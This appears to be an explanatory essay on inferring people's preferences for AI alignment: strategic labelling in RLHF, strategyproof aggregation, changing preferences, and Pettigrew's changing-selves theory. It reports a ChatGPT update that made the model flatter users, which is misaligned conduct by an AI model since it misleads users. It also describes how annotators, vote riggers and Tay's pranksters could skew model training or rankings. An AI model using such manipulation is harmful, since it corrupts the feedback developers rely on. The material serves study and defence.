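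The calculation is the same as for the thermostat: 3 × 25 − (18 + 20) = 37. A person can't always demonstrate something so extreme, but a computer can quickly find the closest feasible demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues tested this with two simulated people on a 5-by-6 grid. When the two had similar tastes, the second did best by being honest. When the first cared only about something the second didn't value, the second did better by taking a misleading path.

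The proposed remedy is for the machine to learn from choices that directly affect the people who make them. Suppose Ana and her colleagues eat what they order today, and the machine uses those orders to choose tomorrow's shared dish. If Ana orders curry, she gets 0.5 today and 1/3 on average tomorrow, a total of about 0.83. If she orders pie, she gets 0.4 on both days, a total of 0.8. She now does better by ordering curry, the dish she prefers of the two.

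Fickinger and colleagues call such an arrangement collegial, meaning that people earn a large enough share of their reward through their own actions. Person $i$ maximises

$$\beta R_i(\text{own work}) + R_i(\text{robot's work}),$$

where $\beta$ now measures how much people care about the results of their own work compared with the robot's. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$ and $\beta$ is greater than $M$, nobody gains by choosing anything other than a favourite option. Doing so would cost at least $\beta$ and could improve the robot's choice by at most $M$. If rewards can be fractions, $\beta$ must be greater than $M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. Fickinger and colleagues define $M$ as the most that a single step can yield, but for a task with many steps this argument needs $M$ to be the most that the whole task can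 yield.

The required $\beta$ becomes very large when someone is almost indifferent, though a much smaller one can still help. In the canteen, with utilities that add up to 1 and $\beta = 0$, one third of all possible tastes make a person's best choice depend on what the others choose. At $\beta = 1$, one ninth do. Someone who values the dishes at 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08 would still order their second-best dish at $\beta = 1$. They lose 0.04 at each lunch by pretending to prefer it and gain about 0.11 from the shared meal, so they would need to eat three such lunches before honesty became the better choice.

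In a gridworld simulation with one honest and one strategic person, the strategic person became honest when $\beta$ was above 100, and total welfare rose significantly. This threshold is hard to interpret because the simulation used a squared distance between features instead of the reward from the robot's work.

The condition is hardest to meet where a robot is most useful. If people cook for a week and the robot then cooks for ten years, $\beta$ is about 0.002. People who work honestly also reveal mainly their favourites. Suppose Ana values three dishes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second dish has the highest total value, but neither of them would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest rewarding a person only the first time they choose each option, so that they work down from their favourite. The robot then chooses at random, favouring options that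 people chose early. With $M$ now the number of options, its distortion (the worst-case loss of welfare) grows roughly as $\sqrt{M \log M}$.

### Strategic labelling

Annotators who compare a chatbot's answers usually have no stake of this kind, because they don't have to live with the answer they pick. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators may have reason to lie once they understand that RLHF combines their answers by a Borda-like rule. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, B's Borda score of 0.7 beats A's 0.6. If just over a fifth of all annotators, all from the majority, pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls below 0.6 and A wins. The minority can't retaliate, since they already rank A last.

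Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the problem for $k$ labellers whose rewards are weighted sums of features. They show that labellers can manipulate two existing methods designed for diverse preferences. In the worst case for one of these methods, a single labeller can remove almost all of the achievable welfare by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. But Gibbard's results imply that, without further assumptions, a fully strategyproof method must follow one labeller or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, it therefore achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, which is 1% with 100 labellers.

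Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the model can adjust every feature independently, and they settle for labellers being approximately honest. Their method estimates a separate reward function for each labeller and takes the median weight on each feature. It allows for estimation error by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result. Because the model can adjust features independently, the best policy pushes each one as far as it will go in the direction of its median weight. A majority therefore decides each feature, and exaggerating gains a labeller nothing. If the model could only be friendlier by writing longer answers, a labeller who wanted friendliness might gain by pretending to like length.

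With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each labeller, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss of welfare is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term comes from using the median in place of the mean, and the second from estimation error. To double the number of labellers without increasing the second term, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total.

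The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the mean as more people join. That assumption is reasonable when tastes are symmetric, but it fails in the earlier case where 70% of users gain 1 and 30% lose 3. The median in that case stays at 1 however many people label, so this method gives the same wrong result as RLHF.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask which rules are strategyproof when utilities are weighted sums of features, leaving estimation aside. They find a large family of such rules, in which people vote separately on each question the model will face. Each question has two possible answers, and a person's total utility is a sum over the questions, so nobody gains by voting against their own preference on any of them. Their main example is random dictatorship, but the family also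 includes majority voting on each question. Fully describing the strategyproof rules remains an open problem.

A random dictatorship doesn't require a separate model for each person. One model that varies its answers in the right proportions can give each person the same expected welfare as separate models would, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes. The worst-case welfare loss still has no upper limit, because a large majority with a weak preference can outvote a few people with a very strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because people's preferences rarely conflicted in this way.

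Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if labellers make no errors. This is compatible with the Borda example because it concerns a different kind of model. They assume that the model chooses randomly between two options and, on average, reproduces the labellers' split. In the Borda example, the model always gives the highest-scoring of three responses. Real systems probably lie between the two because of the penalty for straying from the original model.

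### Who has a reason to lie?

Paid annotators usually have little to gain from misreporting their preferences. Each of InstructGPT's contractors would also have needed a good idea of the others' answers to manipulate the result well. A developer can also compare annotators and investigate anyone who often disagrees with the rest. A contractor working for a company or government with an interest in the model would be a more serious concern, but for most annotators carelessness is the more likely problem.

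Users of a deployed system may care much more, and their ratings can affect a model that everyone shares. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting how much the model flattered users. It doesn't attribute this to deliberate manipulation.

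Users can also organise. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, people who were attached to it campaigned on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored it within days. Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the campaign. It shows that some users cared enough to act together, though they protested openly rather than giving false ratings.

Fickinger and colleagues give a real case of manipulation. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. A rule such as the median limits the effect of extreme inputs but not of extra ones. In the office example, the third person could get 25 degrees under the median by inventing two colleagues who also want 25.

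Public chatbot leaderboards have the same weakness. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate attacks on Chatbot Arena, and found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank. Rigging votes on every comparison worked far better than rigging only those that included the favoured model, because a Bradley–Terry fit links all the models' scores. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site has no bot protection or other defences. Both results come from offline simulations, so they are not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

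Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate one another's fact-checks, is closer to a shared decision among people with opposing aims. Its algorithm favours notes that people with different views find helpful, and removes raters who often disagree with the final decision. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the real algorithm on simulated ratings in which some raters consistently marked down helpful notes. When these raters made up less than roughly 10% of the total, the algorithm removed most of them. A larger group shifted the consensus enough to avoid removal, and at about 12%, none of the helpful notes appeared. Truong and colleagues also cite reports of politically motivated down-rating on X.

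A developer guarding against fake accounts needs to know that each rater is a real person who votes once. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, because abusive messages would then have had consequences for their senders. This is another form of the collegial condition. Using work accounts also discourages honest people from expressing unpopular preferences under their own names, so a machine that learned only from such accounts would get a distorted picture of what they want.

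## Can behaviour show that a preference has changed?

People change what they do for many reasons, so even those with no motive to mislead a machine can be hard to interpret. Suppose Ana's household robot does her food shopping. She asked for meat for her first 20 dinners and vegetables for the last five. If nothing had changed and the order were random, all five vegetable dinners would come at the end about once in 53,000 times. So something has almost certainly changed, but it may not be her preference.

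| Explanation | What changed | What else we would expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New taste | She enjoys meat less | She turns it down even when it is free and she is alone |
| New information | She read that meat is bad for her heart | She goes back to meat if she learns the report was wrong |
| Price | Meat costs more | She buys it on special offer and eats it at friends' houses |
| Habit | She repeats her last order without thinking | She chooses differently when the shop closes and she has to decide afresh |
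| Company | A vegetarian friend is staying | She orders meat when the friend is out |
| Lapse | She is too tired to cook what she really wants | She regrets it and soon returns to meat |

If a preference is a ranking of outcomes, only a new taste is clearly a change of preference. After reading about heart disease, Ana may value flavour and health exactly as she did before but expect eating steak to have different effects.

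Some observations separate these explanations much better than others. Suppose the robot thinks a change in Ana's taste and her friend's visit are equally likely explanations for her ordering vegetables. When she eats alone, Ana would order meat with probability 0.1 if her taste has changed and 0.9 if it hasn't. If she orders meat on the one evening her friend is out, the probability that the friend explains the vegetables rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Another month of dinners with the friend wouldn't help the robot tell which explanation is right, because both predict that Ana will order vegetables.

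### When the robot knows every choice

Suppose the robot could run every such test and knew what Ana would order in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it still couldn't work out what she wants. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is the decision procedure that turns $R$ into behaviour, biases and mistakes included. If $\pi$ is everything Ana would do, the robot has to find a pair for which $p(R) = \pi$. At least three very different pairs produce vegetable dinners:

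- Ana likes vegetables and chooses what she likes best.
- Ana likes meat and always chooses what she likes least.
- Ana likes everything equally, and her planner orders vegetables whatever her reward function is.

A planner that ignores the reward function is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone rules none of them out. For the same reason, behaviour alone can't show that the reward function has changed. The robot can explain Ana's switch after dinner 20 by a new reward function and the same planner, or by the same reward function and a new planner, in which case Ana still wants meat but has become bad at getting it.

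*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Watching perfect choosers in enough different environments can reduce that ambiguity. It doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the robot knows Ana's behaviour everywhere. The robot can't rule out a large shortfall either. Whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the worst shortfall any plan could have.

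Preferring the simplest pair of reward function and planner, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, doesn't rule out degenerate pairs. Every pair has to generate Ana's behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. A degenerate pair is hardly longer than that. It can copy the behaviour, give a reward of 1 for whatever Ana does and add a planner that picks the highest reward. Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

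Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the exact size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational. The claim is plausible, but the minus-sign argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the reasonable pair being complex. Even if that pair were very simple, its opposite would be about as simple.

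### What the robot has to assume

People judge one another's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. One is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones. It rules out the possibility that Ana loves meat but always picks what she likes least.

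This removes the strangest explanations but leaves some ordinary ones. Suppose Ana orders vegetables when she plans ahead and a burger when she is tired. A robot will infer that she prefers vegetables if it assumes that people err more when tired, but that she prefers the burger if it assumes that tired people stop pretending. Observing more dinners of the same kind won't settle this, because the two assumptions differ on which of her choices to count as mistakes.

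Ana could also say that she no longer likes meat. Her statement is another piece of behaviour, so the robot needs an assumption about when people report their wishes accurately. That assumption can fail, since even the order of questions changes how people describe their values, but it is usually safe when the subject is dinner. What Ana says and what she buys can be misleading for different reasons, so the robot can be more confident when they agree.

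We could also look at how someone decides. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have called because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have called because his confidence convinced her that he had an even better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and her call fits both. If we could see that her decision depended on her cards and not on Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money. However, we would first have to know which part of her brain represents the cards.

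Controlled variation, such as offering meat at half price or on an evening without the guest, helps the robot learn what Ana would do in each situation, so it can separate the effect of price from that of company. But the robot can't use these tests to distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because both predict the same result in every test. To work out what she wants, it also needs an assumption about her errors.

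### Fixed tastes or preferences made on the spot

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) make the strong assumption that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. In their theory, people don't value goods directly, but value things they produce from goods, time and skill, such as the appreciation of music. Listening to good music builds skill, a form of "consumption capital", so each later hour of listening produces more appreciation. People then listen to more music because appreciation takes them less time to produce, even though their taste for it hasn't changed.

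Ana may likewise want good dinners as much as she always did, but have learned to cook vegetables well. Harsanyi similarly treated all differences between people as differences in the inputs to one common function.

The theory makes testable predictions. A temporary rise in the price of meat should change Ana's dinners very little, because learning new recipes wouldn't be worth the effort. A permanent rise should change them more. It should also change a young person's dinners more than an old person's, because the old person is more skilled at cooking meat and has fewer years to benefit from new skills.

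Stigler and Becker also treat habit as a way to save effort. If comparing shops costs $C$, a dinner costs $p$ and the price Ana pays rises by a fraction $\delta$ with each purchase since her last comparison, she does best to compare again after about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

purchases. With $C$ = £2, $p$ = £5 and $\delta$ = 1%, that is about nine. A robot that dates a change in her circumstances from her first new order could therefore be more than a week late.

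Stigler and Becker call unstable tastes "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has stalled. They accept that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable, and ask readers to judge the hypothesis by its usefulness. This is the right test, because anyone can keep the assumption of fixed tastes by adding another variable to the utility function, even an unobservable one. The hypothesis explains behaviour only when the added variable can be measured, like a price or hours of practice.

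Many psychologists, notably Paul Slovic, think people often have no stored preference and construct one when asked. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, even though the digits didn't change their income, skills or knowledge of the goods.

On this view, Ana's answers should vary with the wording of the question, the other options on the list and what she was just thinking about, even within a single afternoon. If tastes are fixed, her answers should stay the same until a cost, a skill or a belief changes. A researcher could compare the two views by asking the same people twice in one day with different wordings, and again months later with the same wording. If the answers differ as much within the day as they do over the months, the difference over the months is poor evidence that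 a preference has changed.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected some of the data needed for such a comparison. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences in seven surveys. They also named new experiences they had planned and rated six preferences that each might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, which is a large shift for two weeks. But this figure counts every such shift, including those that would have happened without the event.

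Each view probably suits different choices. Ana decides about dinner every day and soon finds out whether she was right, so fixed tastes and growing skill could reasonably explain changes in her choices. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers to a question they have never considered is more likely to be forming a preference on the spot, and the way a machine presents the choice may help shape that preference.

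### People who are still finding out what they like

Ana may have a fixed taste that she hasn't discovered yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person. In each round the person asks for an option, the robot decides which option to provide, and the person finds out how good it is. The robot sees what the person asks for but not how much they enjoy what they get.

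Suppose Ana would usually enjoy lentils more than meat, but the first lentils she tried were burnt. She asks for meat, and a robot that always buys what she has requested most often keeps buying it, so she may never try lentils again. Chan and colleagues prove that this can go on forever when the person always requests whatever has been best so far. The robot can avoid this by occasionally providing each option, less and less often over time, and otherwise providing whatever the person has requested most. It then eventually finds the best option if the person most often requests the one with the best average so far. When Chan and colleagues used a computer to search for good strategies, the robot first tried different options for the person, then watched what the person chose, and then provided the option it judged best.

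A person who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. Suppose Ana repeats her order after a good dinner and switches after a bad one. She will keep abandoning her best dish after a single bad dinner, and a robot that assumed each order reflected a settled preference would think her taste kept changing. But the robot can tell from each order whether the last dinner was good. If dinners are either good or bad, a robot that counts the good and bad dinners for each dish can do as well as the best possible learner who experienced every dinner directly.

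Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer without intervening. They first assume only that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the best option by assuming it is whatever the person chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that option is than the others, because the person may stop choosing the others almost entirely.

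If the person's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, they keep choosing worse options at rates that depend on each option's value. An observer who knows $\beta$ can then use how often the person chooses each option to recover the whole reward function, apart from its arbitrary zero point. In both cases Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward function stays fixed, so their results can't show whether it has changed. One clue is that a person who is learning well should switch less and less often, while a person's tastes can drift at any time.

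### How fast should old choices lose weight?

Other methods let the reward itself change. Suppose the robot is estimating the probability that Ana's next order will be meat. Counting all 25 dinners equally gives 20/25 = 0.80. The robot could instead give the latest choice a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64 and so on. The vegetable dinners then have a total weight of 3.36 and the meat dinners 1.62, so the estimate is 1.62/4.98, or about 0.33. The table shows both estimates after five more dinners.

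| Dinners so far | Equal weights | Discount of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 meat, 5 vegetable | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Then 5 more vegetable (her taste has changed) | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Or then 5 meat (the guest has left) | 0.83 | 0.78 |

If Ana's taste has changed, the discounted estimate is much closer to the truth, and the equal-weight estimate would need 35 more vegetable dinners to fall to a third. If she had a vegetarian guest, the discounted estimate of 0.33 is a bad guess about what she wants on her own, though the estimate recovers quickly once the guest leaves. Discounting also makes the estimate less accurate when nothing changes. If Ana always had an 80% chance of choosing meat, the typical error after 25 dinners would be about 0.08 with equal weights and 0.13 with the discount.

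*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks changing rewards in a similar way, by keeping the estimate's step size constant as data accumulate. If the robot moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new choice, five vegetable dinners lower it from 1 to $0.8^5$, which is again about 0.33.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to direct preference optimisation, one of the direct alignment algorithms. A comparison made at time $t$ gets the weight $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is the discount. For $d$ parameters, their theory recommends

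$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}},$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on how far the true parameters have moved in total. With one parameter and $T = 25$, a $\gamma$ of 0.8 corresponds to a $B$ of 1. If nothing has changed, $B$ is 0 and old choices keep their full weight. The formula therefore requires a developer to know in advance roughly how much preferences have changed, which is what the robot is trying to find out about Ana.

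In experiments with a Llama 2 model, discounting older data was up to 20% more accurate than the ordinary method when most preferences had flipped recently, and matched it when none had. Adding the date to each prompt didn't help much. But Son and colleagues simulated all the changes, for instance by switching from one reward model's labels to another's, and tested the models on the newest preferences. They didn't test temporary changes, such as those caused by a guest who later goes home. In real pooled data, labels can also shift because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind.

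Another approach is to look for the fewest changes in preference that explain the data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this as one of its assumptions for choosing between reward functions that change over time. One change explains Ana's 25 dinners. If she returns to meat when her guest leaves, the explanation requires two changes, or none if the robot also records who was at the table. Recording the right circumstances may therefore help more than choosing the right discount.

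*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personal assistants built from real people's online histories, treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. This is a sensible way to recognise a lapse, but a pattern can also repeat because of circumstances. Someone may eat five vegetable dinners because a guest is there, without any change in their own preferences.

Current language models tend to make the opposite mistake and rely on users' old preferences for too long. Li and colleagues simulated users who talked to an assistant for six months. When a life event changed a user's preferences, the user mentioned the event but not the new preference. All 25 models tested chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right answer from five options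 52.8% of the time. Scores would be higher on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history.

Some of this may be reasonable caution, since fewer than one fifth of the events in the human study produced a shift large enough for Li and colleagues to count. They simulated the users because a real history can fit several sequences of preferences, so there would be no certain right answer to score against. For two of the newest models, supplying only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence stating the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. An assistant could often get that sentence by asking the user.

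## Whose preferences count when one person's preferences change?

Suppose Ana's household robot asks whether her preferences have changed, and she says they have and probably will again. The robot still has to decide which preferences to serve. Russell asks whether it should be those of the person in 2022, those of the person in 2035 or an average of the two. He also finds it hard to explain how anyone could rationally choose to change their preferences, since doing so makes them less likely to bring about what they want now.

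### The nobleman's promise

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it, but he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals and expects to lose his. So he signs a document that will give them the land when his father dies. Only his wife can cancel it, and she promises to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, after his father dies, he asks her to cancel it.

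Parfit thinks she should refuse. This is puzzling, because someone who has received a promise can usually release the other person from it. Parfit's explanation is that the middle-aged man is, in a sense that matters ethically, a different person from the one who received the promise.

A robot in the wife's place couldn't rely on a simple rule. If it always served the nobleman's current preferences, it would help him write the document and then cancel it decades later, making his precaution worthless. If it always served his later preferences, it would refuse to help him write the document. If it always served his earlier preferences, it would reach Parfit's answer in this case. But suppose the young man had been greedy, feared growing generous and made his wife promise never to let him give any land away. Few people would want her to hold him to that. Our judgement about Parfit's case may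 therefore depend less on which values came first than on which were better.

Acting on present preferences alone is more reasonable when those preferences are conditional. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides today but probably won't at that age. If he wants the trip only on condition that he still enjoys such things, a robot acting on his present preferences would save the money. The nobleman, by contrast, wants the peasants to have the land whatever he later comes to think.

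### A sum over one person's selves

Pettigrew (2019) treats a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group, as a chief executive decides for a company that someone else will run later. An outcome's value to the group is a weighted average of its value to each self.

Suppose Ana can train as a police officer. She values her independence and doesn't much like the idea. But research that Pettigrew cites indicates that police training makes recruits value conformity more, so she expects to like the work once she is doing it. Leaving aside her past selves for now, suppose her present and later selves value the options as follows.

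| Option | Ana now | Ana later, after that choice | Sum | Average with two thirds of the weight on Ana now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 2 | 9 | 11 | 4.33 |
| Decline | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5.33 |

She should accept if the weights are equal and decline if her present self has two thirds of the weight. The answer changes when her present self's weight passes 5/9.

In a sense, the two numbers in the "later" column belong to different people. The 9 is how much Ana would value police work if she had become an officer, and the 4 is how much she would value her life if she had declined. The sum leaves out how each Ana would value the life she didn't choose.

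Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities from the Pareto principle, while Pettigrew argues for a weighted average using distance. When a person's selves disagree, any combined set of utilities must differ from some of theirs, but it shouldn't differ more than necessary. With two selves and two outcomes, we can plot each self as a point on a plane, using its utilities for the two outcomes as coordinates. The weighted averages form the straight line between the two points. From anywhere off that line, moving to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both selves, so a combination that isn't a weighted average is further from both than it needs to be. This holds for ordinary straight-line distance, which Pettigrew defends with further axioms.

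He combines only utilities this way and takes the probabilities from the present self. All of Ana's selves want her to believe the truth, so none can complain if she uses her best current estimate, but they have no common aim in what they value.

A rule of this kind can rank the same options differently depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew attributes this objection, which comes from the literature on group decisions, to Hild. Pettigrew's answer is to use a description detailed enough to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about. This would be hard for a robot, which would have to know what Ana will care about in 2035 before she does.

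The distance argument doesn't determine the size of the weights. Putting all the weight on the present self, or all of it on a later one, still gives a weighted average, so the argument doesn't rule out either of the simple rules that caused trouble for the nobleman.

### Putting the selves on one scale

The sum is meaningful only if 9 for the later Ana is more than 6 for the present one. This is the same problem as comparing Ana with Ben, but harder in one respect. When the robot added Ana's and Ben's utilities, the zero of each scale didn't matter, because moving it changed every option's total by the same amount. But accepting and declining produce different later selves, each with her own scale, so moving one zero changes only one option's total. If we move the officer's zero so that her 9 becomes 6, the total for accepting falls from 11 to 8 and Ana should decline. Pettigrew therefore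 has to fix both the zero and the unit.

He rejects the rule that gives every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Under that rule, someone who imagined a new and more horrible torture would raise the value of a lemon ice cream. Another idea is to find things that Ana values equally before and after the change, such as chocolate ice cream. But utilities belong to whole outcomes, and Ana the officer values eating chocolate ice cream as an officer more than her earlier self did, because she values everything about being an officer more.

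His own solution compares differences in value. Suppose Ana now values a career in music at 9 and one in police work at 2, a difference of 7. If she judges that her liking for police work will grow by that same amount, the later Ana must value it at 2 + 7 = 9. A second judgement of this kind, about another outcome, fixes the rest of the later scale.

Pettigrew thinks people can reasonably make such judgements, because they only have to compare differences. That seems right for someone who has recently changed and can remember both sets of feelings. It is more doubtful for someone looking ahead to a life unlike any they have known. A robot that watches Ana's choices is in a weaker position still and would have to ask her, because her choices in 2022 and in 2035 each reveal a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit.

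### How much should each self count?

Pettigrew finds almost no weights that rationality requires or forbids. He instead offers considerations for choosing weights, most of which come from Parfit's idea that what matters is how closely two selves are connected. A self may deserve more weight if it shares memories and beliefs with the present self, as selves close in time usually do, or if it holds similar values. A past self may also deserve weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

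That last suggestion conflicts with a common view. The philosopher Richard Brandt, for example, called it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine gave up time with her friends for years to practise music and to study, so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she stopped caring about music, and now she wants to take up a university place in physics that her studying earned her. Pettigrew compares her to a student whose late grandmother worked long hours to educate the family. If the student may reasonably take her grandmother's hopes into account, Blandine may take her earlier self's hopes into account too. This shows that giving weight to past selves is permissible, but not how much weight to give them.

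Similarity of values matters because giving a person's past, present and future selves equal weight can favour giving in to oppression. Suppose Ana lives under an oppressive government. She can campaign against it, which would make the country slightly freer, an outcome her past, present and future selves would all value at 2. Or she can teach herself to love the government, an outcome worth 1 to each of her past and present selves and 5 to her future self. With equal weights, campaigning scores 2 and converting scores 7/3, so she should convert. Pettigrew finds this conclusion monstrous. Campaigning wins if the converted self's values are so far from Ana's present values that this self gets less than a quarter of the total weight.

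Weighting selves by similarity also limits how much influence a later self can gain by having stronger preferences. Pettigrew imagines a man called Fernando who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but who expects to regret it when he retires. If the weights were fixed, a strong enough regret would outweigh his present wish to give. If the weights depend on similarity, a later self with more extreme preferences counts for less. But this protects Fernando's present wish only if the weight falls at least as fast as the regret grows.

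Similarity favours whatever someone values now, good or bad. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but expects to prefer charity when she retires. The reasoning that commits Fernando to charity also commits her to the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably give extra weight to Fernanda's retired self because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate that, but it can also accommodate countless other considerations, so Burri thinks it gives only limited practical guidance.

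Pettigrew anticipates much of this in his book, where he says he is offering things to reflect on when setting the weights. Burri herself doubts that any decision theory can do much better. That may be enough for a person making up their own mind, but it is less help to a robot's designers, who have to give it some weights or some way of asking for them. If they follow Burri's suggestion, they must also decide which of Ana's preferences are morally better, which gives them much more power over her than choosing between years would.

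### Choices that nobody can assess beforehand

In the table, we assumed that Ana could predict how much she would value being an officer. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *Transformative Choice* that people can't make this kind of prediction for some choices. In her view, people who don't know what it is like to be a parent cannot rationally decide to become one on the basis of what they think it would be like for them. Becoming a parent lets them learn something they could not have learned in any other way, and it often changes their preferences too.

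Pettigrew replies that Ana can treat her future utilities as uncertain too. Suppose evidence from people like her suggests an 80% chance that she would come to value police work at 9 and a 20% chance that she would still value it at 2. The expected value to her later self is then 7.6. The total for accepting falls from 11 to 9.6, so she should decline even with equal weights.

Paul objects that this makes Ana defer to strangers' feelings about a decision that should be her own. Telling a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour doesn't show him what green looks like. Another philosopher, Sarah Moss, objects that thin statistics don't give Ana knowledge, which she thinks decisions require. Pettigrew agrees that thin statistics are a poor basis for a decision, but he thinks that justified probabilities are enough and that people can often get them from better evidence.

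Paul proposes that people should instead make these choices by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like, including what sort of person it would make them. Ana can know today whether she wants to discover this about life as an officer. But a wish for discovery can't be the only basis for choosing, since nobody would choose a terrible experience just to find out what it is like, and ruling out terrible experiences requires some idea of how they would turn out.

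Her objection applies less strongly to a robot predicting Ana's reactions than to Ana herself. The robot doesn't need to imagine being an officer, and it may have records of thousands of people who became officers. But if its job is to help Ana decide for herself, a forecast she can't connect with her own experience may not be much use.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described similar choices in her 2006 paper *Big Decisions*. She used the term "opting" for knowingly taking an irrevocable step that will change who you are, when the life you turned down continues to matter to you. She doubted that ordinary standards of rational choice apply to opting, because they judge a choice by the person's preferences, and those differ before and after the step. People often avoid opting by drifting, taking small steps that each seem unimportant but eventually change them anyway.

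A robot could deliberately suggest a small step, such as a month as a police volunteer. This would give Ana some of the experience that Paul says she lacks. But it might also start to change her preferences, so that she would judge the trial by slightly different preferences from those she had when she agreed to it.

### Preferences that fit a bad situation

How much weight each of a person's selves gets makes no difference when they all agree, and sometimes they agree because the person has never had much to hope for. The political theorist Jon Elster studied such cases in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes a belief, but Elster was mainly interested in people who stop wanting what they can't have. He called the resulting preferences adaptive, and distinguished this change, which happens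 without the person noticing, from the deliberate effort to want less that Stoics and Buddhists recommend.

Sen used the same idea to criticise economists who measure welfare by how well people's desires are satisfied. People who have been poor or powerless all their lives often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small things. He cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, after the Bengal famine, in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. A robot that sent doctors to people who complained about their health would have sent most of them to the widowers.

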